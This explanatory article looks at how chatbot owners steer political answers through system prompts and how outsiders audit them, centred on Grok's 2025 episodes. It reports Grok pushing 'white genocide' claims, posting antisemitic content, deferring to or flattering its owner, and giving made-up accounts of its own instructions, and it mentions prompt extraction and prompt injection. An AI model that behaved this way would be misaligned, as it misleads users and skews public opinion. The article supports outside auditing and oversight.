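# Outside audits of how owners steer a chatbot's politics through system prompts

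## What is a system prompt, and how can an owner use it to steer opinions?

A system prompt is text that the company running a chatbot places before everything users type. It sets the chatbot's name, tone and limits, and can also include instructions on how to handle politics. Most users never see it. Because the same text goes into every conversation, editing it can shift a whole product's political answers in an afternoon. The owner is the company, or the person controlling it, that decides what instructions and training the chatbot gets. Steering is a deliberate change by the owner meant to move the answers toward a chosen position. The best-known suspected case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone altered its prompt.

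Suppose someone opens a chatbot app and asks whether their city should cap rents. The company's software joins the system prompt, any earlier messages and the new question into one long text for the model. A classifier, a small program that sorts requests, may block the question at this point. If the app has a search tool, the model can request a search, and the software adds the results to the same text. The model then generates a reply from all of this text, one word or part of a word at a time. A filter may change or stop the reply before it reaches the screen. The user sees the question, the answer and perhaps some links.

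*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) distinguishes the model that comes out of training from the system people use, which also includes the system prompt, classifiers, filters and other machinery the developer adds. This whole system is often called the deployed model. Editing the prompt doesn't change the weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and make up the model itself. Programmers can also reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send it questions, usually without the consumer app's system prompt. The app and the API can therefore give different answers to the same question on the same day.

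Companies build their models so that the system prompt's instructions take priority over the user's. In a harmless example from *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), the system prompt asks for healthy recipes, so a user who asks what to cook gets healthy ones. But models often fail to stick to complicated instructions, particularly in long conversations, so a system prompt can strongly influence their answers but can't guarantee them.

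Adding one sentence to a system prompt can change a chatbot's answer, as in this invented example. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the chatbot says that rent caps protect sitting tenants from sudden increases but tend to discourage new building, so much depends on how short of housing the city is. The owner then adds, "On housing, give most weight to the interests of people who rent." Now the chatbot says that a cap would bring quick relief to families at risk of losing their homes, and that the city can exempt new buildings to address the worry about construction. The second answer contains nothing false and even mentions the objection, but it favors rent caps, and a user who has not seen the first answer cannot tell that it changed.

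Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, give a real pair of such answers, on abortion. With a bare "helpful assistant" prompt, the model listed common ground and points of division. They then added an instruction to answer as a respected member of a conservative Christian community, letting the faith influence the answer without ever mentioning it. The model now wrote of protecting "the most vulnerable and defenseless among us" and recommended adoption and support for mothers, without mentioning religion. The unsteered answer serves as a baseline, but it can also have a slant. Here it presented "safe, legal, and rare" as something most people agree on, though many opponents of abortion would disagree.

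### Where an owner can act

The system prompt is one of several places where an owner can intervene. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot as a stack of layers, each inheriting from the one below. According to the paper, training text changes slowly, later tuning changes faster, and a company can rewrite a system prompt in response to events.

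The lowest level at which an owner could steer a model's opinions is its training data. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, and an owner could add or remove whole categories of that writing. This is an expensive and imprecise way to change an opinion. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite the builders of C4, a large collection of web text, who tried to filter out harmful content but also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

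Later training on preferred answers is more precise. In the usual method, as Timoneda describes it, the developer first shows the model questions paired with good answers. A few thousand pairs, perhaps only a thousand, are enough for it to follow instructions on subjects the pairs don't cover. The model then writes four to nine answers to each prompt in a new set, human raters rank them from best to worst, and further training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rank highly. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters follow a guide, and whoever writes it has to specify which political questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing, so an owner who wanted a lasting political tilt could rewrite the guide.

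Kröger and Barkett chose the system prompt for their experiments because changing it takes little effort and requires no costly retraining.

Search sources and filters operate outside the model. An owner can favour or exclude certain outlets in the search results, and the model will summarise what it receives. The system prompt can also influence which sources the model looks for and how it treats them. The Grok 4 prompt that xAI published, which Kröger and Barkett reprint, instructs the model, on controversial questions, to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Filters can suppress an answer but are poorly suited to writing a new one.

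The comparison below is approximate, and companies differ.

| Place | Cost | Speed | Reversibility | Trace for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high: a new training run | Months | Only by training again or going back to an older model | A new model version; the cause is nearly impossible to isolate from answers alone |
| Later training on preferred answers | Moderate | Days to weeks | Good, if the owner kept the earlier weights | Answers change in the API as well as the app; there is no text to read |
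| System prompt | Almost none | Minutes | Complete: restore the old text | A readable text, if the owner publishes it or someone extracts it; a sudden shift in the app that the API may not share |
| Search sources | Low | Hours to days | Easy | The links in the answers, where the app shows them |
| Filters | Low to moderate | Hours to days | Easy | Refusals, stock phrases, answers that break off |

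Editing the system prompt is the cheapest way to steer a chatbot's opinions, but also the easiest to expose, because a journalist can quote the instruction, whereas a slanted guide for rating answers during training affects only the model's weights. An owner who expects scrutiny therefore has a reason to steer through training instead, even though it is slower, and a clean published prompt is weak evidence that nobody has steered the model. Timoneda judges that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour, since developers disclose only part of the process. Comparing the app with the API helps separate the effects of the prompt from those of training, but not always. Neumann and colleagues point out that API customers can set their own system prompts but cannot access the provider's underlying one.

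The US government's list of places to look is much the same. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December memo, sets out how federal agencies should apply an executive order against ideological bias in the chatbots they buy. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), an agency may ask a vendor about training, system-level prompts, and the kinds of output its filters restrict.

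### What steering is not

A chatbot can lean politically without anyone having steered it. Kröger and Barkett summarise studies in which language models tended to give liberal answers on social issues, and much of that may come from the training text or from the preferences of the people who rate answers during training. Training also teaches models to agree with people. Timoneda explains that raters tend to prefer answers that share their views and that the model generalises from this, so a conservative and a liberal can each get a reply that suits them. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the behaviour that makers intend from the behaviour a system shows in use. Steering concerns intended behaviour, but an outsider can observe only the behaviour in use. An auditor can use a chatbot's answers to establish that something changed and when, but needs a document, a leak or an admission to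 establish what the owner intended.

Because steering depends on intention, it also includes deliberate corrections, though owners may not like that description. A company that finds a leftward lean and edits the prompt to bring the answers back to the middle may well seem justified, but it has still decided where the middle is and moved the model toward it.

A persona that the user requested is different, because the user knows why the answer is one-sided, as when someone asks for a socialist's case against private landlords. The federal memo makes a similar exception. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that vendors should not intentionally encode political judgments unless the user prompted them or can readily access them. The same socialist persona would go against that guidance if it sat in a system prompt that nobody outside the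 company could read.

A business customer, such as a newspaper or a bank, can build its own assistant on another company's model and add its own system prompt on top of the provider's. Neumann and colleagues found that each party sees only its own instructions, and the end user sees neither prompt. If a newspaper's assistant gives slanted answers, the slant could come from the newspaper, the model's provider or training. An auditor who wants to know what the provider is doing should therefore test the provider's own app.

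### Who checks from outside

An outside audit is a test of a deployed model by people who do not work for its owner. It is nearly always a black-box test, meaning that the auditors can see the model's answers but not its weights or instructions. Some auditors also collect system prompts that companies publish or users extract, and hobbyists do much of this collecting.

Academics have run the largest tests. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). MIT researchers are now studying how chatbots answer voters in the 2026 races, but they told Tiffany Hsu of the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).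 For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters fed false narratives to several chatbots, which debunked them about three-quarters of the time. The evaluation company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

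Three-quarters right and 90% failing don't really conflict, because the two tests used different questions and grading standards. Neither was designed to detect steering. A single round of questions shows how a chatbot answers that week. To catch an owner changing the answers, someone has to ask the same questions before and after the change, and since nobody outside knows when it will come, they have to keep asking. A daily schedule like the one the MIT team used in 2024 could catch such a change.

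An ordinary user is in a much worse position. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson told the chatbot that it had previously refused to discuss politics with him at all. OpenAI may have changed something since then, or he may have phrased the request differently, but nothing on his screen could show him which.

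### How many people, and how much persuasion

*Americans and AI 2026*, a February survey from the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults use chatbots, about a quarter of all adults use them at least daily, and 13% get news from them. ChatGPT has the largest audience, at 44% of adults. Grok, which has the longest record of suspected steering, reaches at most about a tenth.

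Elections are still a minor use of chatbots. In October 2026, Pew surveyed 5,273 U.S. adults about the coming midterms and found that 8% used chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that 8%, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (2026, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*), 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. The 40% figure is based on 427 respondents and has a margin of error of almost six points. Even 3% of adults is a large audience for a private adviser whose instructions voters cannot read.

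*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, with 19,145 participants in all and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first, some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Others watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video making the same case, and a control group watched something unrelated to politics. Compared with the control group, the conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5.

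On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase to $15 an hour moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video advertisement. This comparison is less reliable than the immigration result, which compares people randomly assigned within one experiment. The minimum wage video failed to load and participants saw a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study, where it was 9.7 points, and reweighted it to fit the new sample. With the unadjusted figure, the chatbots' lead falls from 7.7 points to 3.9.

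The second experiment, in November 2025, dropped the advertisement and had newer models argue against what each participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 11.8. For an owner, the most important finding may be that a few lines of instruction, with no retraining, were enough to make a general-purpose model argue for one side. In the first experiment every chatbot argued the side it was assigned, and in the second Chen and colleagues record a single refusal, by Claude, which discussed both sides instead.

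These numbers do not carry over directly to a quietly edited system prompt. The chatbots were trying to persuade people, over a median of seven turns and, in the first experiment, about 600 words of argument. That is far more persuasion than one slanted paragraph about rents. The participants came from an online survey panel, and the researchers measured their attitudes immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show how much of the effect lasts a week. A steered product would influence people less each time, but they would use it again the next day.

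## What was changed in Grok's instructions in 2025, and how did outsiders find out?

People can use Grok in an app or tag it in a post on X, Musk's social network, and get a short public reply. Grok was unusually easy to monitor because anyone could read and save these replies and ask the same question again. Between February and July 2025, outsiders caught it behaving oddly on politics four times. In three of these cases, an instruction had changed. In the last, Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions, although nobody could find an instruction telling it to.

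### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February, and its answers soon embarrassed its owner. Users shared screenshots in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company dealt with it by adding a line to the prompt that kept Grok off the subject.

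On February 23 an X user named Wyatt Walls posted a different line, which told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". MacRumors (2025) reported that it came from the part of the prompt that deals with search results. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that users had asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asked to see its "thought process", which mentioned the instruction. Grok could still discuss misinformation but was told to ignore sources that accused the two men of spreading it, so a user would have seen an ordinary answer without their names.

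A chatbot can make up instructions when someone asks for them, so the screenshots alone would have proved little, but Babuschkin confirmed the line the same day. He blamed an employee from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had pushed the change without asking anyone. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his post as saying "Elon was not involved at any point." xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and when Nolan tried the question for an article the next day, Grok answered that Musk amplifies disinformation.

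If Babuschkin's account is true, Musk did not order the change. But the account doesn't explain why an employee expected such a line to be welcome, or how the company's review missed it.

The restored answers were gone by April 13. The Decoder found that neither Grok 2 nor Grok 3 would name Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, even after rephrasing and follow-up questions. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder inferred that the company had modified the model's behaviour in some other way, perhaps by further training. The similar change in both models is some evidence for this, but both may have been using the same search results, which could also have changed.

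### May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies on X. For several hours that day, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has repeatedly amplified. Users got these replies when they asked about the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer's salary, HBO Max's new name, cuts to Medicaid and a picture of a dog.

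Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Outsiders could spot the problem without statistics because Grok brought up farm murders in answer to unrelated questions, such as one about baseball. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

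xAI did not publish the altered text. It said only that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok produced its own version when users asked, according to which the prompt told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to work this into unrelated answers. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, repeats the wording but warns that Grok is not a reliable reporter on itself.

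The replies fit that version only in part. The reply about Scherzer described the claim as "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had called it "imagined". Whatever its wording, the instruction seems to have forced the subject into the answers without fully changing what the model wrote about it.

Outsiders suspected the prompt before xAI commented. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone would edit the prompt to change a bot's output very fast, with no regard for the effect on everything else. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on May 15 it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone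 had bypassed the review process for prompt changes. xAI restored the old prompt but did not say who had made the edit. Someone deleted many of the replies, so the record of that day depends heavily on screenshots.

xAI then made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the company's words, as IT-Online reprints them, the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok".
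- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to incidents with Grok's answers.

Meanwhile Grok had begun to cast doubt on the Holocaust. On May 15 it called itself "skeptical" of the figure of six million murdered Jews because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder suggested this was a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told the model to distrust mainstream narratives. That detail again comes from Grok's own version of its prompt. The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not said whether the edit and the Holocaust answers were connected, but *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company blamed the edit. By May 21 Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

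### July: the published lines and the antisemitic posts

In June, an X user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Later that month he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. On July 4 he announced that Grok had improved significantly.

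Over that holiday weekend xAI added two instructions to Grok's prompt. One told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The other told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. This time outsiders could read the text in the prompts that xAI now published, without having to coax it out of the chatbot. The Verge reported the change. When users complained that Grok had moved to the right, Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, pointed to the new lines as the likely reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

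Grok's answers about electing more Democrats or Republicans set off the complaints. Asked about electing more Democrats, Grok replied that it "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. When a user then asked the same about Republicans, Grok said that electing more of them "isn't inherently bad", again citing Heritage, according to *No Grok No*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Swapping the party is a crude but sensible test because it rules out a model that is negative about all politicians, though this was only one pair of answers in one thread.

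Grok then produced much worse posts, which xAI traced to a separate cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code behind the X account fed Grok instructions that the company had already retired, according to the apology covered in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). On Tuesday morning in Poland, Grok answered users' questions about politics with obscene abuse of a politician. Later, a troll account with the Jewish-sounding name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and Grok, tagged into the thread, wrote "and that surname? Every damn time". When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, it answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

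xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video documentary with a detailed timeline, points out that the monitoring team promised in May should have been on duty all night. Polish users saw the change before anyone at the company did.

xAI took four days to give a full explanation, and its account changed during that time. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that on July 9 Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and also blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. On July 12 xAI published a fuller account, which the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. Its engineers had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour went away. xAI concluded that three lines had together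 led Grok to echo whatever leaning a thread already had, including hate speech. In the first, xAI told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

In *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, Willison first guessed, wrongly, that the two published lines had caused the problem. He later noted that the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its public collection of prompts.

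To fix the problem, xAI deleted the retired code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also briefly withdrew the published line permitting politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the company restored an earlier prompt with that permission on July 15. xAI evidently considered the published line to be its policy, unlike the retired instructions, which it regarded as a mistake.

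Members of Congress soon linked the July incident to the one in May. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), they asked xAI what testing it did before an update, whether it had followed a different process on May 14, and what had happened to the extra checks it had promised.

### Could a prompt edit do this on its own?

Some observers thought xAI's explanation was too convenient. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, found it "very credulous" to blame the posts on a prompt update, arguing that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism and rape fantasies with a tweak of that kind. Read writes in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that many people had raised similar doubts. Musk gave the objection some support. He wrote on July 12 that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but had found "too much garbage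 coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model underneath (reprinted in Maginative, 2025).

By contrast, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. xAI's ablations also suggest this, though xAI ran them on its own product and outsiders could not repeat them on the live account.

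I don't think these views conflict as much as they seem to.

If xAI's engineers did the ablations properly, the three lines were necessary for the posts, but the same lines might have had little effect on a model with better safety training. Willison made a similar point in response to Bicking, arguing that even if the prompt did trigger the behaviour, its ability to do so suggests that xAI's safety work was looser than its competitors'.

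Users also contributed to Grok's behavior. Early on July 8, Grok praised Hitler when baited but called him a genocidal monster when someone followed up. People shared screenshots of the praise, and 80,000 Hours speculates that Grok, which can search live posts on X, may then have picked up its new persona from the screenshots' popularity. Users alone have caused similar behavior before. In 2016 they baited Tay, Microsoft's Twitter bot, into praising Hitler within a day of its release, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

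The objection is much weaker when applied to ordinary political steering. Kröger and Barkett turned a neutral answer on abortion into a conservative one with only a short instruction, so the line about media bias could easily have tilted Grok's answers even if its training had no weakness.

### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the antisemitic posts. Within two days users noticed that, when they asked its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes went to see what Musk thought. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription to check. He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok 4 displays a summary of its steps as it works, and this one showed a search of X for posts by Musk containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The answer was "Israel".

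Willison got this result on his first attempt, but another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked Grok whom "one" should support, rather than whom it supported, it exceeded the one-word limit, running several searches and producing a long comparison of the arguments. Other testers found searches for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none when they asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

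Willison checked whether the system prompt was the cause by getting Grok to recite it, along with the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt asked for sources representing all sides. His best guess was that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

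xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It had already added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not the desired policy for "a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. Now it added an instruction, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that answers must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A separate edit told the model not to trust web pages about itself, because a search for its own surname had been turning up the "MechaHitler" meme.

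The company's promise to fix the model matters more than the new line, because in making it the company conceded that the habit came from training. Neither the promise nor the search log shows whether the model learned to defer to its owner by accident or because somebody rewarded it for doing so.

### What is known about Musk's own part

Musk publicly complained about particular Grok answers, promised to change them, and asked for politically incorrect material to train on. He came closest to admitting that he worked on the system prompt personally in a July 12 post about spending hours on it. But that post describes an attempt at repair and doesn't establish who wrote any of the earlier lines.

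The company denied Musk's involvement in February. In May it called the edit unauthorized without naming anyone, and Musk had not commented when Platformer published its account. The case that he was behind these changes rests on motive and timing, which justify only suspicion. The February line protected him, and the May edit promoted a claim he often repeats.

The case that Grok's owner steered it is stronger for the lines published in July. Musk objected in public that Grok relied on legacy media, and within weeks its prompt included an instruction to assume media bias. According to The Decoder, the New York Times tested Grok's answers under successive prompts and found that some changes directly followed his complaints. Quiroz-Gutierrez still called it unclear whether Musk was driving them. That makes little difference to whether this was steering, because xAI published the lines as its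 own, so its owner is responsible for them whoever wrote them. By contrast, the February and May edits were made by employees acting without permission, if xAI's account is true.

xAI's political instructions went beyond the system prompt. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, Business Insider reviewed internal documents in which xAI told the people labelling its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology".

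### Later episodes and other companies

In November 2025 Grok began to flatter Musk, ranking him above LeBron James for fitness and above Albert Einstein for intelligence. Posts disappeared again, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the model, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. In response, users asked the same questions with Bill Gates's name in place of Musk's and often got far more critical answers, VentureBeat reported. If the wording alone had caused the flattery, Gates should have received it too. The comparison shows favouritism toward Musk, but not whether it came from an instruction or from training.

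In August 2026, by which time the company was called SpaceXAI, Grok instead made false accusations against Musk, its owner, and called for an assassination. An explanation given in Grok's name blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text where the model will read it and may obey it. Outside manipulation is plausible because an owner is unlikely to order accusations against himself, but Grok's explanations of its own behavior are no more reliable than they were in May 2025.

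Other companies also use prompts for quick fixes, mostly on harmless subjects. In April 2026 Willison found a line in the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, forbidding it to talk about goblins, gremlins and raccoons unless they were relevant. An earlier Claude prompt included the fact that Trump was president, because the model's training data ended before the 2024 election. Neither instruction was an attempt to steer the model's politics. Outsiders would have more trouble catching an unannounced political edit at one of these companies than they had with Grok, because these companies' chatbots mostly answer people in private.

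The prompt that Anthropic itself published for Claude Opus 5 contains a line closer to politics, which Willison posted in August 2026. In June the company had suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored them on July 1 after the government lifted the restrictions. The prompt tells Claude to confirm these events if asked, and to describe the export controls fairly without offering its own opinion. Anthropic evidently included the line because the events came after Claude's training data ended. Still, the company was a party to the dispute, and the prompt refers users to Anthropic's own statement for further details.

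## How far can published and leaked system prompts be trusted?

A published system prompt is good evidence that the company uses the instructions in it, but does little to show that the company uses no others. The Grok prompts that outsiders could read on GitHub in July 2025 did not include the three lines that xAI blamed for the chatbot's antisemitic posts. Leaked prompts can fill such gaps, but if a leak comes from a chatbot reciting its instructions, the chatbot may have made them up.

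### What the companies publish

Anthropic keeps the fullest record. Since August 2024 it has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, along with older versions. By June 2026 the archive covered 13 models, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety and openness. Anthropic was still adding to the archive in November.

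xAI started publishing after the "white genocide" replies of May 2025, in a repository (a project folder that keeps a history of changes) on GitHub. In its July 2025 index the Future of Life Institute recorded the company's promise of regular updates. By November, the Future of Life Institute found, the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok account on X and a feature that explains posts, plus text that xAI inserts into requests made through its API.

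The updates then stopped. The 2026 index, which uses evidence up to June 3, dates the last one to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page from a service that tracks open-source projects, is consistent with that date. It lists the repository as a year old and the latest change as six months old. Both pages still describe the repository as regularly or actively updated, presumably because nobody had revised the descriptions.

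An unchanged repository could mean unchanged prompts, but I doubt it here. The index lists nothing in the repository later than Grok 4, while *System Prompts Leaks*, an online collection of prompts that users have extracted, has an entry for Grok 4.2. The company may have resumed publishing after June. In July 2026, under the name SpaceXAI, it did release the prompts for Grok Build, its tool for programmers, along with the rest of the tool's code. Willison noted that the company released everything in a single batch, so there were no earlier versions to compare.

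OpenAI, Google and Meta published no prompts for their chatbots in any of the three editions of the index. OpenAI does publish its Model Spec, a rulebook of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave, and Meta has promised something similar. A rulebook sets out what a company aims for in training, but it doesn't reveal the system prompt its chatbot is currently using.

| Company | July 2025 | Latest evidence from 2026 |
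|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts for the website and mobile apps | The same, with dated versions for each model (November) |
| xAI / SpaceXAI | Prompts on GitHub, with a promise of regular updates | No update after December 2025 (June); coding tool's prompts released separately (July) |
| OpenAI | None for ChatGPT | None for ChatGPT (June); a public rulebook and the coding tool's instructions |
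| Google | None for Gemini | None for Gemini (June) |
| Meta | None for its own chatbot | None (June); a rulebook promised |

In April 2026, Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. He didn't say why he left out xAI, but xAI's public prompt repository hadn't changed for about four months by then.

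The pattern is nearly reversed for coding tools. OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the French company Mistral have published the prompts for theirs, while Anthropic withholds the prompts for Claude Code and for Cowork, its assistant for office work. These published prompts are of little use to a political auditor, since few people ask a coding tool about politics.

Publishing can also hurt a company in court. Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, is suing xAI over sexualized images that Grok made of her. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), her lawyers rely heavily on the system prompt, which they say told Grok that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI*, a summary of press coverage, says these instructions were posted publicly. If so, xAI can't easily dismiss them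 as something the chatbot invented. The lawsuit doesn't explain why the updates stopped, since they ended months before the July filing, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that a public prompt can be used as evidence against its owner.

### What comparing versions can reveal

A dated archive lets anyone compare two versions of a prompt and see which sentences changed. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the archive's page for that model, has three versions, dated July 24, October 30 and November 9.

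All three system prompts contain an identically worded passage telling Claude to describe the export controls on Anthropic's own models fairly and without personal opinion. If Anthropic had replaced it in October with a line calling the controls unjustified, anyone comparing that prompt with July's would have found the change within minutes.

Comparing the three versions of Opus 5's prompt would not show whether the passage was new, because the first version already contained it. A reader would have to compare Opus 5's prompt with an earlier model's. Comparing texts also cannot establish whether Claude obeys the instruction.

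The same page records a larger political change in the October 30 version, four days before the midterm elections. Anthropic added a paragraph on politicians, candidates and parties that requires Claude to treat every side with the same willingness, effort and tone, and to describe a politician's record without volunteering arguments for or against. Another new passage bars Claude from answering a question about voting by pointing people to the candidate or party associated with their ideology or other characteristics.

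Six days after the election, Anthropic revised the voting instructions. Claude should now give people as much help as it can in deciding how to vote, organizing its help on each race around the priorities they have mentioned. It may name a candidate who fits their views, but never a party, and it may not fill out the ballot for them.

With these edits, Anthropic deliberately and publicly changed how its chatbot handles elections. An auditor who noticed in mid-November that Claude had begun naming candidates more readily would find a likely explanation in the archive, but would have to guess at the reason for a similar change in ChatGPT or Gemini. However, Anthropic doesn't give reasons for the edits in the archive. It also supplies the dates itself, and an outsider can't confirm from the page that a prompt went live on the date listed.

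Willison has automated the comparison with a program that checks Anthropic's pages every day, stores each new version and has a language model summarize the differences. He uses an OpenAI model because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own instructions, which might bias it. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a long section on copyright that appeared with Claude Fable 5.1. The section forbids Claude to reproduce lyrics, even a single chorus, and it arrived within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, and so do I, but the timing only suggests a motive and doesn't prove one, as with Musk's complaints about Grok.

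While xAI kept its repository up to date, outsiders could also catch very small edits there. In July 2025, xAI told Grok 4 not to trust web pages about itself, and Willison saw the company later add the words "even when asked" to that instruction.

### What the published text leaves out

The lines that xAI blamed in July 2025 are the clearest case of prompt text that a company never posted. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that xAI updated the public repository by hand, so its completeness depended on whoever last pasted text into it.

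Careless pasting may be only part of the problem, because the lines came from instructions that xAI thought it had retired. Its staff could have copied the current prompt to GitHub faithfully that night and still have missed them. Auditors need to know what a company's servers actually send to the model, but a repository kept by hand records only what the company believes it is running.

SourcePulse notes that xAI publishes its prompts as templates. A template has named blanks, called variables, that the software fills in when a conversation starts. Most variables are harmless, such as the one for the current date and time in Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5.

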